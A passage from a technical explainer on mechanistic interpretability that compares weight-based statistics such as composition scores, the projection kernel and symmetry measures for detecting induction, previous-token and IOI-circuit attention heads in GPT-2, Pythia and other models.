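Each matrix has a norm of √10. Head A's keys read dimension 3 strongly but ignore dimension 4. The product $W_{QK}^A W_{OV}$ has a single nonzero entry, 9, so the key-composition score is 9/10 = 0.9. Head B's keys read both dimensions that the earlier head writes, but read weakly where it writes strongly. The product has two entries of 3, so the score is √18/10, or about 0.42. The random level in four dimensions is 0.5, so subtracting it from B's score would suggest that B reads the earlier head less than a random head would, even though B's keys depend only on the dimensions that the earlier head writes.

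The score can reach 1 only if both heads use a single direction. A head that writes 64 directions with equal strength can't score above 1/8, even when a later head reads exactly those directions.

### The figure that measured something else

Elhage and colleagues used the score on a two-layer model without MLPs. They found key composition between one first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token, and some second-layer heads, which turned out to be induction heads. They found no significant query or value composition, and most heads did not seem to compose at all.

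Chris Olah, one of the researchers, later explained in a correction that the figure was wrong. The team had written a software library that reordered long matrix products to save computation. As with the 64 × 64 shortcut, this is safe for traces and nonzero eigenvalues, but the library also did it for the Frobenius norm, which can change. For key composition, the norm they wanted was

$$\|W_Q^\top W_K W_O W_V\|_F,$$

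where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ belong to the later head and $W_O$ and $W_V$ to the earlier one. The library instead calculated one of

$$\|W_K W_O W_V W_Q^\top\|_F \quad\text{or}\quad \|W_V W_Q^\top W_K W_O\|_F.$$

Both of these contain the factor $W_V W_Q^\top$, which compares what the earlier head reads with what the later head's queries read. Key composition doesn't require these to overlap. In the example, A's queries read dimensions 1 and 2, as the earlier head does, and all three formulas give 9. If A's queries read dimensions 3 and 4 instead and its keys stay the same, the correct formula still gives 9, but both mistaken formulas give 0.

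Induction heads do have this overlap, because their queries represent the current token and have to match keys containing a token that the previous-token head has moved one position along. Olah pointed out that the mistaken score therefore responded very strongly to induction heads and filtered out other kinds of composition.

The corrected figure showed more composition than the original, mainly because two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The link to the previous-token head was as important as before. The error affected no other figure.

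A separate experiment supported the conclusion that value composition mattered little. Elhage and colleagues recorded the model's attention patterns and ran it repeatedly with those patterns fixed. In the first run, they replaced what each head added to the residual stream with zeros. In each later run, they added the head outputs saved from the previous run instead, which allowed chains one head longer. Chains of two heads improved the model's predictions only slightly. Because the attention patterns were fixed, the experiment couldn't test query or key composition, where the figure was incomplete.

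The original figure looked plausible. The researchers used it to find the induction heads, and the attention patterns confirmed that those heads were real, so they had no reason to suspect that other links were missing. But a plausible figure is weak evidence that the code computes the intended statistic, especially if the error favours the mechanism people find most interesting. Comparing the fast calculation with a direct one on a few small matrices would have been a better test.

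The trace formula given earlier for a single head's norm is also a correct shortcut here, with $A = W_Q^\top W_K W_O$ and $B = W_V$.

### Weaknesses of the correct score

Even without the bug, the composition score has problems. Yamagiwa and colleagues emphasise that the weights in the average let a few directions with large singular values dominate. The squared score for a pair of heads in GPT-2 small has 64 × 64 = 4,096 terms, but for many of the highest-scoring pairs, the largest 10 to 100 terms supplied most of the total.

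These weights would be reasonable if a head's inputs were spread evenly in all directions, because the Frobenius norm measures the typical size of a matrix's output for such inputs. But real residual-stream vectors cluster in some directions, so a head may have a large singular value for a direction that its inputs seldom contain.

The score can also change when the same model is written with different weights. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $W_2$ with $W_2A$ and $W_1$ with $A^{-1}W_1$ leaves their product unchanged but generally changes the norms in the denominator. This matters because researchers often simplify a model's weights before analysing them, for instance by folding part of layer normalisation into neighbouring matrices. Yamagiwa and colleagues took the 20 highest-scoring pairs for each kind of composition in GPT-2 small, 60 in total, and counted how many included a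 head with a known role in the IOI task. The count was 20 with the original weights but only 9 with the simplified ones, although both sets produce the same outputs.

Finally, in GPT-2 small, the norm of the QK matrices is large in the first layer and falls with depth, while the norm of the OV matrices gradually rises. A uniform change in size would cancel out of the score, but for value composition, pairs with larger norms tended to have lower scores, with a rank correlation of −0.386. The extra size is probably concentrated in directions that later heads don't read much.

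### The projection kernel

Yamagiwa and colleagues propose to ignore the singular values and measure only the overlap between the subspace that the earlier head can write to and the subspace that the later head's queries, keys or values can read from.

Principal angles describe how two subspaces are positioned relative to each other. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on until the dimensions run out. Two planes that meet in a line have a first principal angle of 0, and the second is the angle at which they cross. For subspaces of dimension $m$, the projection kernel is

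$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos^2\theta_i,$$

which runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to $m$ for identical ones. If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the cosines are the singular values of $U^\top U'$. The kernel is therefore $\|U^\top U'\|_F^2$, and there is no need to find the angles.

The projection kernel is closely related to the composition score. Let $P = UU^\top$ and $P' = U'U'^\top$ be the matrices that project vectors onto the two subspaces. Projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, so $P^2 = P$, and $P$ is symmetric. Hence $\|P\|_F^2$ equals the trace of $P$, which is $m$, and the same is true of $P'$. In the same way,

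$$\|P'P\|_F^2 = \operatorname{tr}(PP'P'P) = \operatorname{tr}(PP') = \|U^\top U'\|_F^2 = \text{PK}.$$

Dividing by the two squared norms gives $\text{CS}(P', P)^2 = \text{PK}/m^2$, or

$$\text{PK} = \big(m\,\text{CS}(P', P)\big)^2.$$

The projection kernel is proportional to the square of the composition score of two matrices whose nonzero singular values are all 1.

It can reverse the order of two heads, as the earlier example shows:

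| | Head A | Head B | Random level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition score | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.5 |
| Principal angles | 0°, 90° | 0°, 0° | |
| Projection kernel | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The composition score ranks A well above B because A reads the earlier head's strongest direction, but the projection kernel gives B the maximum score and A a score at the random level.

For key composition, the kernel depends only on the earlier head's $W_O$ and the later head's $W_K$. Although a head's individual matrices are partly arbitrary, replacing $W_O$ with $W_O S$ for an invertible $S$ leaves the kernel unchanged, because the head can still write the same directions.

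It also changed little when Yamagiwa and colleagues simplified the weights. Of the top 60 pairs, 42 included a labelled head before the simplification and 41 did after. The kernel is invariant to rotations of the residual stream but not to every invertible change, so this stability isn't guaranteed.

The drawback of the projection kernel is that a direction the head hardly uses counts as much as its strongest one. Multiplying the head's whole output by 0.001, or only a single direction of it, wouldn't change the kernel. The composition score would change in the second case.

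### Agreement overall, disagreement at the top

Yamagiwa and colleagues first compared the projection kernel and the composition score on a model with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. For key composition, the projection kernel was large only for the two pairs consisting of a previous-token head and the strongest induction head. The composition score was large for just one of those pairs and was relatively high for many other pairs.

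They then calculated both for all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head in GPT-2 small. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares orderings and runs from −1 to 1, was high over all pairs but disappeared among those in the top 3% on either statistic:

| Composition | All pairs | Pairs in either top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.885 | −0.251 |
| Key | 0.844 | −0.110 |
| Value | 0.866 | 0.186 |

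Part of this drop comes from how the pairs were selected. Suppose students sit two exams that measure the same ability, with a little luck involved. Among those in the top 3% on at least one exam, many were lucky on that exam and not on the other, so the two scores are only weakly correlated within this group. The low correlations therefore don't prove that the statistics measure different things. But anyone looking for circuits examines the top-ranked pairs, and which pairs those are depends largely on the choice of statistic.

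Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the top 20 pairs from each measure for each of the three kinds of composition. Of the projection kernel's 60 pairs, 18 joined two of the 36 labelled heads described earlier, compared with 3 of the composition score's 60. Drawing 60 pairs at random from all heads would give about 4. The projection kernel's pairs included query links from S-inhibition head 8.10 to name mover 9.6 and to two backup name movers, as the IOI circuit predicts. The composition score's list included none of these links, even when extended to the top 30.

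The projection kernel also missed some known links. Duplicate-token and induction heads send information to the S-inhibition heads, but the overlap between their output weights and the S-inhibition heads' key weights was too small to rank in the top 30.

It also drew attention to an unlabeled head, 4.7, which had unusually high overlap with many earlier and later heads. Its value weights read directions that many earlier heads write, and its output weights write directions that many later heads' keys read. Yamagiwa and colleagues guessed that the head might attend to its own position and pass on the information there. On random repeated tokens, it gave an average of 36% of its attention to its own position, the sixth-highest figure in the model. This is a modest success for discovery from weights, but it's unclear what the head contributes, since the residual stream already carries information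 forward at each position.

### PR-AUC and ROC-AUC

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the area under a curve (AUC). A precision-recall (PR) curve shows, for every threshold, what share of the flagged items are positives (precision) and what share of all positives are flagged (recall). The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect ranking and roughly equal to the share of positives among all items for a random one.

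The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of positives flagged against the share of negatives flagged. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive ranks above a randomly chosen negative. A random ranking scores 0.5, no matter how rare the positives are.

ROC-AUC and PR-AUC can differ greatly when positives are rare. Suppose a list contains 10 positives and 10,000 negatives, and 100 of the negatives rank above all the positives. The ROC-AUC is 0.99, because each positive ranks above 99% of the negatives. But someone working down the list would see 100 false alarms before the first positive, and the PR-AUC is only about 0.05. The PR-AUC matters more to an auditor who has time to check only a few heads.

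### How well the scores find labelled heads

Yamagiwa and colleagues first ranked pairs of heads and looked for labelled heads near the top. A quarter of the heads in GPT-2 small have labels, so a random ranking would have a PR-AUC of about 0.25. They repeated the test on two other small models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, using labels from earlier work on the same task. They also tried a simple version of the composition score that applies the formula directly to $W_O$ and the one matrix that reads from it.

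| Model | Statistic | Query | Key | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| | Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |
| | Simple version | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 | 0.303 |
| BLOOM-560M | Projection kernel | 0.358 | 0.283 | 0.164 | 0.268 |
| | Composition score | 0.151 | 0.157 | 0.114 | 0.141 |
| | Simple version | 0.266 | 0.261 | 0.145 | 0.224 |
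| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | Projection kernel | 0.247 | 0.369 | 0.137 | 0.251 |
| | Composition score | 0.140 | 0.275 | 0.156 | 0.190 |
| | Simple version | 0.152 | 0.379 | 0.135 | 0.222 |

In GPT-2 small, the composition score was clearly better than chance only for key composition. The projection kernel had the best average in all three models, but ignoring singular values explained only part of its advantage. The simple version, which only leaves out the two matrices that aren't directly involved, closed about 30% to 65% of the gap. For value composition in GPT-2 small, two general measures of matrix similarity, linear centered kernel alignment (0.409) and Procrustes similarity (0.428), did better than any statistic in the table.

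This test is loose because it counts a head as correct if the head has any role in the IOI task, whether or not it composes with the other head in the pair. It would count a pair of unrelated name movers as two successes, and a real link between heads that serve some other purpose as two errors.

The second, harder test concerned similarity rather than composition. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared weights of the same type, such as the keys of two heads, and checked whether heads with the same label ranked as most similar. An average class had only about 14 positive pairs out of 10,296, so a random ranking would have a PR-AUC of about 0.0014. The projection kernel reached 0.047, and the composition score 0.013. The two measures had much closer ROC-AUCs, at 0.809 and 0.785.

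The projection kernel's average PR-AUC of 0.047 is over 30 times the chance level but still low. An ROC-AUC of 0.809 means that, on average, nearly 2,000 wrong pairs rank above a right one. The average PR-AUC also depends heavily on induction heads, which had a PR-AUC of 0.229 and accounted for about 70% of the total across the seven classes. Without them, Procrustes similarity would have had the highest average. The induction heads' key weights were especially similar, with a PR-AUC of 0.685. For previous-token heads, the composition score did better than the projection kernel, at 0.049 against 0.019.

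In the other two models, the projection kernel again had the best PR-AUC on this test, 0.027 in BLOOM and 0.032 in Qwen2. But in Qwen2, the composition score had the higher ROC-AUC, 0.804 against 0.781, so which statistic looks better can depend on which of the two metrics is used.

All three models have fewer than a billion parameters, and all the labels come from one task. The random-subspace baseline described earlier wouldn't be a good substitute for labels, because even an ordinary pair would look highly significant against it. In GPT-2 small, the baseline's standard deviation is only about 0.11, while the average kernel for trained weights of the same type is 7.65, more than 2 above the random mean.

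### Scoring one direction at a time

Scoring each direction separately also stops strong directions from hiding weak ones. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found that heads known to interact in GPT-2 small didn't reliably have higher composition scores than random heads. They used the singular value decomposition to split a head's matrix into 64 parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction, and calculated the score for each part.

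If a part writes the unit vector $u_i$, its score is $\|W_2 u_i\|_F / \|W_2\|_F$. The part's own singular value cancels out, but the reading head's singular values still affect the score. In the four-dimensional example, the two parts of the earlier head score 0.95 and 0 with head A, and 0.32 and 0.95 with head B. Head B therefore reads the weaker direction strongly, which was not apparent from its overall score of 0.42.

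Merullo and colleagues found clear outliers among the composition scores in GPT-2 small. One part of S-inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average for query composition with name mover 9.9. Each of the other S-inhibition heads also had a part that stood out. For value composition, duplicate-token head 3.0 composed with the S-inhibition heads mainly through two parts. The researchers saw a similar pattern in Pythia-160m, where one part of an inhibition head dominated its composition with a name mover.

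They tested these parts by zeroing one singular value of the weights at a time and measuring how much more attention name mover 9.9 gave to the correct name than to the repeated one. Removing the top-scoring part of a single S-inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7% to 14%, though removing it from head 7.3 had little effect. When they kept only the top-scoring part of each S-inhibition head, the difference fell from 0.7 to 0.3. When they instead kept only the part with the largest singular value, it fell to 0.04. The parts with the largest singular values therefore contributed almost nothing to this behaviour, which supports the objection to weighting by singular values.

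The method found no outlier for key composition between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5, probably because this link has to carry a token's identity, which takes many directions, while an S-inhibition head mainly has to indicate whether to avoid the first name or the second. If so, the two repairs suit different links. The projection kernel sums overlap across all directions and did find links from previous-token heads to induction heads, but it could easily miss a link that uses one direction out of 64.

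Rotary position embeddings cause a further difficulty because they give a head a different QK matrix for each distance between positions. Merullo and colleagues give this as a reason their query and key scores don't apply to models with these embeddings. The projection kernel avoids the problem because the rotation doesn't change which directions the queries or keys can read.

Later work also uses singular vectors. According to Yamagiwa and colleagues, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) extended the decomposition to MLP weights, and Franco and colleagues (2026) studied how closely the singular vectors of QK matrices match the directions that represent features in a running model.

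Merullo and colleagues also used their scores to look for links between heads. Starting from one part of S-inhibition head 7.9, they could pick out much of the rest of the IOI circuit without running the model, although they judged this by eye and had to know where to start. They also searched for heads that compose with name mover 9.9 and found four that earlier studies hadn't connected to copying. One part of head 8.3 had the highest score.

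The researchers couldn't tell from the weights what head 8.3 does, so they ran the model. After "I saw the book. I am reading the", the head gave about 35% of its attention to "book", compared with about 5% when the verb didn't suit the noun. This suggested that it directs the name mover's attention to words that fit the context. But adding a large multiple of that part's output direction to the residual stream raised the name mover's average attention to the words chosen by head 8.3 only from 9% to 12%, and the effect varied between texts.

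## Induction: matching tokens across two heads

A model needs two attention heads in different layers to continue a sequence that has occurred before. For example, after the words "lamp cup door lamp", "cup" is a reasonable guess for the next word because it followed the earlier "lamp".

The first head, a previous-token head, attends from each position to the token just before it and writes that token into the residual stream. The second head, the induction head, uses the current token for its query and the tokens the first head wrote for its keys.

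| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (current) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | lamp | cup | door | lamp |
| Token moved here by the previous-token head | none | lamp | cup | door |
| Match with the current "lamp" | no | yes | no | no |

The match at position 2 makes the induction head attend to "cup", and the head's OV matrix then raises the logit of "cup". If the current token hasn't occurred before, the head attends to the first token of the text and does nothing, according to Elhage and colleagues. The algorithm doesn't depend on which words usually follow one another, so it also works on repeated sequences of random tokens.

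This behaviour depends on weights outside the induction head. If the earlier head attended two tokens back, "lamp" would move to position 3 and the later head would copy "door". If the earlier head attended to its own position, the later head would attend to both occurrences of "lamp". The later head's weights are identical in all three cases, so no statistic computed from them alone can define an induction head.

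### The composed matrix

The weights of both heads together give a matrix that shows which tokens match. Suppose the current token is $a$ and the previous-token head has moved token $b$ to some position. The moved token then contributes the entry in row $a$ and column $b$ of

$$C = W_E^\top\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}\, W_E$$

to the attention score. Here $W_{QK}$ belongs to the induction head and $W_{OV}$ to the previous-token head. A large diagonal makes the induction head attend to positions that follow an earlier copy of the current token. Matching is thus the attention counterpart of copying, and the same statistics can measure it. Attention weights depend only on differences within a row, so centring this matrix means subtracting each row's mean instead of each column's.

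In the lamp example, let the residual stream have six dimensions. The embedding uses the first three, one for each word, and the previous-token head copies them to the last three. The induction head's queries read the first three dimensions and its keys read the last three. In 3 × 3 blocks,

$$W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ I & 0 \end{pmatrix}\qquad
W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\qquad
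W_{QK}W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The composed matrix $C$ is the identity, so its eigenvalue score is 1. The induction head's own QK matrix has only zero eigenvalues, and multiplying it by the embeddings without the earlier head gives a matrix of zeros. A single-head eigenvalue score is therefore 0/0, which is undefined, even though the head works perfectly.

### The 2021 corner test

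Elhage and colleagues tested their account of induction on a two-layer model without MLPs. They scored each head on how positive the eigenvalues of its expanded OV matrix were and how positive those of its composed QK term were. All the induction heads scored very high on both.

The researchers raised the objection that they had first noticed these heads because of their large composition scores and were now examining the same composed term. They replied that a large term need not have positive eigenvalues, and that the selection did not require positive OV eigenvalues either.

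The first part of the reply is correct. Reversing the sign of the previous-token head's output weights reverses the sign of every eigenvalue of the composed matrix but leaves the composition score unchanged. The reply holds even given the software bug described earlier, which brought the selection closer to the test. The faulty code calculated the norm of a matrix that has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the composed matrix without embeddings. The researchers had therefore effectively selected heads by the size of one matrix and then tested the signs of its eigenvalues, which its size doesn't determine.

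The second part is weaker evidence, because most heads in the researchers' one-layer model had positive OV eigenvalues without being induction heads. The researchers had also already seen the attention patterns, and a head that reliably attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current one has to match tokens somehow. The plot therefore supports their explanation of heads they had already found, but gives little information about how well the test would find new ones.

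The test also does not measure where the earlier head attends. In the six-dimensional example, $C$ would still be the identity if the earlier head attended to its own position. Someone using the corner test as a detector would need separate evidence that the earlier head is a previous-token head.

The test would miss a different induction algorithm. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a version in which a duplicate-token head finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and writes its position into the residual stream. The later head uses this position in its query and attends one place further on. The two heads are linked by query composition, and the relevant matrix compares positions instead of tokens. Its large entries lie one place off the diagonal, so all its eigenvalues could be zero. Elhage and colleagues note that this kind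 of algorithm needs position embeddings in the residual stream, which models with rotary embeddings lack.

### The diagonal score

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, measured matching without computing eigenvalues. Let $P = W_{QK}W_{OV}$ be the composed matrix without embeddings. Their diagonal score is

$$z = \frac{\text{mean of the diagonal entries} - \text{mean of all entries}}{\text{standard deviation of all entries}}.$$

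If the residual stream has $d$ dimensions, the mean of the diagonal is $\operatorname{tr}(P)/d$. When the mean of all entries is close to zero, the standard deviation is about $\|P\|_F/d$, so

$$z \approx \frac{\operatorname{tr}(P)}{\|P\|_F}.$$

The diagonal score therefore nearly always has the same sign as the eigenvalue score, but large off-diagonal entries reduce it. For $M_2$, the earlier matrix with a perfect eigenvalue score and a very large side effect, the trace divided by the norm is 0.02. This ratio can't exceed 8 for heads with 64 inner dimensions. In a model as wide as GPT-2 small, random heads would typically score within about 0.04 of zero.

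Because the score leaves out the embeddings, it counts every direction in the residual stream, including those that don't represent tokens. Song and colleagues therefore added a token matching ratio, the share of tokens that match themselves better than any other token. A third measure, subspace matching, compares the subspace spanned by the ten strongest directions that the first head writes with the subspace spanned by the ten strongest that the second head reads. It is the cosine of the smallest angle between the two subspaces, so it reaches its maximum of 1 if they share even one direction.

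A two-layer model with one head per layer, trained to continue repeated segments of 10 to 19 tokens, was tested on 25-token segments drawn from a different distribution. Around step 2,000, its test error dropped sharply while the diagonal score and subspace matching jumped. A one-layer model never learned the rule.

They then examined GPT-2 and eight pretrained models with 7 to 11 billion parameters. Pairs drawn from the top ten previous-token heads and the top ten induction heads, ranked by attention pattern, had higher diagonal scores than random pairs. Shuffling the QK matrices among the induction heads hardly affected the probability of correct copying, but replacing them with QK matrices from other heads reduced it substantially. The heads in this intervention had passed a screen based on the diagonal score, so the result applies to the pairs with the clearest link. The result also suggests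 that several previous-token heads write to a common set of directions. If so, a pairwise statistic would flag many combinations rather than one distinct circuit.

### Symmetric and antisymmetric parts

Other researchers have looked for traces of a head's function in its own QK matrix, which takes less work than comparing pairs. Let $M$ be this matrix, $S$ its symmetric part and $A$ its antisymmetric part. If $M$ is symmetric, swapping the vectors at two positions leaves the attention score between them unchanged. The antisymmetric part gives the difference between the two directions. The squared norms of $S$ and $A$ add up to that of $M$, so a single number describes the split, though three papers write it differently:

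| Statistic | Formula | Symmetric | Random | Antisymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antisymmetric share | $a = \lVert A\rVert_F / \lVert M\rVert_F$ | 0 | about 0.707 | 1 |
| Symmetry score | $2(\lVert S\rVert_F^2 - \lVert A\rVert_F^2)/\lVert M\rVert_F^2$ | 2 | about 0 | −2 |
| Routing–filtering ratio | $\lVert A\rVert_F / \lVert S\rVert_F$ | 0 | about 1 | infinite |

*The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, 2025) defines the symmetry score, which equals $2 - 4a^2$. Li gives the conversion as $1 - 2a^2$, which omits the factor of 2 in the published formula. Both versions rank heads in the same order, but their values aren't directly comparable.

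Random matrices score 0.707 because

$$\|S\|_F^2 - \|A\|_F^2 = \operatorname{tr}(M^2),$$

which is the sum of the squared eigenvalues. With independent random query and key weights, this sum is tiny compared with $\|M\|_F^2$. The two parts then have nearly equal squared norms, and $a \approx 1/\sqrt{2}$. An antisymmetric share of 0.7 therefore isn't evidence that training gave a head a sense of direction. The ideal induction head in the six-dimensional example also scores exactly $1/\sqrt{2}$, so this statistic couldn't distinguish it from a random head.

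Saponati and colleagues explain how the training objective affects symmetry. When a model learns to predict token $i$ from token $j$, training adds a multiple of $x_i x_j^\top$ to the QK matrix. A model that fills in missing words also learns to predict $j$ from $i$, which adds roughly the transpose. Training a model only to predict the next token adds only one of these terms. They found more symmetry in models trained to fill in words, as this explanation implies. They analysed one matrix per layer, so their results don't show what individual heads do.

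Their paper also defines a "directionality score", which compares unusually large row norms with unusually large column norms. This measures something different from the antisymmetric share. Symmetric and antisymmetric matrices both score 0, because each row has the same norm as the matching column. Rotating the residual stream without changing the model's behaviour can also change this score, but not the antisymmetric share.

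Li uses "directionality" for a third statistic, based on complex eigenvalues:

$$D = \frac{\sum_i |\operatorname{Im}\lambda_i|}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

$D$ is 0 when all eigenvalues are real and 1 when all are purely imaginary. It can be 0 even when the antisymmetric share is large, as it is for $M_2$, where the share is 0.71. If the eigenvalues fill a disc evenly, $D$ is $2/\pi$, or about 0.64. For random matrices with the same singular values as the heads of GPT-2 small, Li measured a $D$ of 0.608.

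Measurements on text can also differ from measurements on weights. *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention* calculated the routing–filtering ratio from attention scores on six texts. The ratio exceeded 1 in only 48 of the 720 heads of GPT-2 Large and 17 of the 384 heads of Pythia-410M. The paper also estimated the number of independent patterns in the antisymmetric part by dividing the sum of its singular values by the largest one. This estimate was two to seven times larger for the weights than for the scores on text. Much of the antisymmetric structure in the weights therefore goes unused on ordinary inputs.

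### A prediction that failed

In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (July 2026), Li compared these statistics with behavioural scores in seven models, each of which handles position in one of three ways. GPT-2 small, OPT-1.3B and GPT-Neo-1.3B add a learned vector for each position to the embedding. BLOOM-1b1 uses ALiBi, which adjusts attention scores according to distance. Pythia-410m, Pythia-1.4b and Llama-3-8B use rotary embeddings.

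Before the analysis, Li registered the prediction that induction heads would look directional. In GPT-2 small, the opposite was true:

| Rank correlation with behavioural score | Previous-token | Duplicate-token | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antisymmetric share | +0.47 | −0.59 | −0.50 |
| Share of eigenvalue size that is positive | −0.63 | +0.59 | +0.57 |

Induction heads resemble duplicate-token heads on these measures, although the two attend to different positions. A weight statistic that tests for symmetric QK matrices with positive eigenvalues would tend to detect both.

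Li argues that the previous-token head has already handled the shift in position, leaving the induction head to match content. This explains why an induction head need not be directional, but not why it should be symmetric. The ideal head in the example also leaves the shift to the earlier head, but its matrix is exactly half symmetric and half antisymmetric by squared norm. The matrix would be more symmetric only if the head's queries and keys read overlapping directions. The negative correlations may therefore reflect something else that trained induction heads do, such as matching the current token directly.

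To check the explanation, Li ranked all earlier heads by their key-composition score with each of six induction heads. The known previous-token head came first every time. In GPT-2 small, this was head 4.11, out of 60 candidates for heads 5.1 and 5.5 and 72 for head 6.9. In Pythia-410m, it was head 5.2, out of 128, 160 and 176 candidates. The six results aren't independent, since they involve only two previous-token heads, but ranking first among 60 or more candidates is hard to attribute to luck. The link from head 4.11 to head 5.5 is the one that Merullo and colleagues couldn't find by scoring one direction at a time.

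The evidence for larger numbers of heads comes from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026), which studied Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Heads with the induction attention pattern had higher key-composition scores with earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers did (all p ≤ 0.0083). Because the comparison was within layers, depth can't explain the difference. The p-values show that the groups differ, but not that the scores can reliably classify individual heads. With 25 induction heads and 300 others, for example, an ROC-AUC of about 0.64 would be enough for a p-value of 0.0083, and a detector with that ROC-AUC would produce many false alarms.

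AI systems can now find some of these heads without a fixed statistic. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small character-level models, each with 24 heads. The embeddings were missing, so Claude could neither run the models on text nor build expanded matrices. In all 15 attempts, its answer included the head that measurably copied. In the study that Kundu replicated, GPT-6 Astra listed exactly the measured copying heads for all three of that study's models. An exact list is stronger evidence, because a long list could include the right head by chance.

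### Which heads need their antisymmetric part

Li also edited GPT-2 small, replacing one head's QK matrix at a time with either its symmetric or its antisymmetric part. Summed over all heads, removing the symmetric part increased the loss on ordinary text by 2.60, and removing the antisymmetric part increased it by 0.39. Removing the antisymmetric part of any single head increased the loss by at most 0.02.

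Removing the antisymmetric part of induction head 5.1 raised the loss on repeated sequences from 0.21 to 1.77. The same edit to previous-token head 4.11 raised it by about half. For two other induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9, the increase was only about 0.03.

The lamp example shows how this damage can happen. With only the symmetric part, the head would also match the token before the current one against the tokens at earlier positions. The word before the second "lamp" is "door", so "door" at position 3 would get the same score as "cup" at position 2.

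None of the spectral statistics that Li tried predicted which heads would be damaged. The correlations of the antisymmetric share, $D$, and even the norm of the antisymmetric part with the damage were not much above 0.1 in magnitude. The antisymmetric part can be large even when the model doesn't depend on it for this task. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 are both induction heads, but they depend on it to very different degrees.

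### Opposite profiles under different position schemes

For previous-token heads, the meaning of $D$ depends on how the model represents position. Li took the five strongest previous-token heads in each model and calculated where their $D$ ranked among all heads in that model:

| Model | Position scheme | Median percentile of $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Learned | 21 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned | 23 |
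| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned | 14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 26 |
| Pythia-410m | Rotary | 89 |
| Pythia-1.4b | Rotary | 85 |
| Llama-3-8B | Rotary | 79 |

All three rotary models rank above all four others. There are 35 ways to choose three models out of seven, so this separation would occur by chance with probability 1/35, or 0.029. This is the smallest p-value possible with these seven models. Two of the rotary models belong to the same family, so the evidence is weaker than it would be with seven independent models.

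The reversal makes sense mathematically. With learned position vectors, a head can use a symmetric rule that gives high scores to both neighbours of a position. Because it can't attend to later tokens, it attends only to the previous one. A rotary head can instead build in a rotation by one position, and rotations have complex eigenvalues.

In the rotary models, most of these heads had $D$ values close to the random level of about 0.61. Those values were high only relative to the median for all heads, which had fallen to between 0.40 and 0.45. A detector based on high $D$ would therefore also flag an untrained head.

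Rotary heads can also attend to the previous token without showing any of this in $M$. Suppose a head reads a single direction that is always present. Its query points at angle 0 and its key at angle $\theta$, and rotary embeddings turn them by $\theta$ per position. The attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is then

$$\cos\big((j-i)\theta + \theta\big) = \cos\theta\,\cos\big((j-i)\theta\big) - \sin\theta\,\sin\big((j-i)\theta\big),$$

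which reaches its maximum of 1 at the previous token, where $j = i - 1$. The first term on the right treats both directions alike and the second distinguishes them, but $M$ contains only the factor $\cos\theta$. It is a symmetric matrix with one real eigenvalue, so both $D$ and the antisymmetric share are 0.

Li removed the sine term from one head at a time in each of the three rotary models. In every model, the largest increase in loss on repeated sequences came from one of the two strongest previous-token heads. Removing the term from head 5.2 in Pythia-410m raised the loss from 0.52 to 2.24. For between 92% and 99% of heads, including other strong previous-token heads, removing it had almost no effect, so the statistic can't show which of several similar heads the model relies on.

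*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) measures how much the rotation in rotary models can change a head's QK matrix. The statistic averages the squared norm of this change over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, then divides by the squared norm of the unrotated matrix. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, its rank correlation with behavioural induction scores ranged from −0.55 to −0.74. Stronger induction heads thus tend to have QK matrices that rotation changes less, as one would expect of heads that match content.

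Bento calls a low value "necessary but not sufficient" for induction. Duplicate-token heads should also have low values, because they match content too. In Mistral-7B, the ten strongest induction heads were all in the lowest 30%, but that is about 300 of the model's 1,024 heads. The statistic could shorten a search, but pairs of heads would still need checking.

### The signature appears with the behaviour

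A statistic that changed before a head took on its role could give early warning during training. Li tested this on 22 checkpoints each of Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, starting from the previous-token head in the finished model and working backwards.

At the start of training, all heads were at the random level. Between steps 512 and 1,000, the future previous-token head's average attention to the preceding token rose from 0.37 to 0.95 in both models. Over the same interval, the share of its rotary weights in the sine term rose from the lowest 4% of heads to roughly the top 10%, and its key-composition scores with the future induction heads also rose. The weight signature and the behaviour appeared together, at least at this spacing of checkpoints. The earlier spectrum did not reliably identify the head.

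The contrast with other heads developed later, as the median $D$ of all heads fell from 0.61 to 0.395 in one model and to 0.453 in the other, mostly after the circuit had formed. A threshold that works on a finished model could therefore fail on an early checkpoint where the same behaviour is already present.

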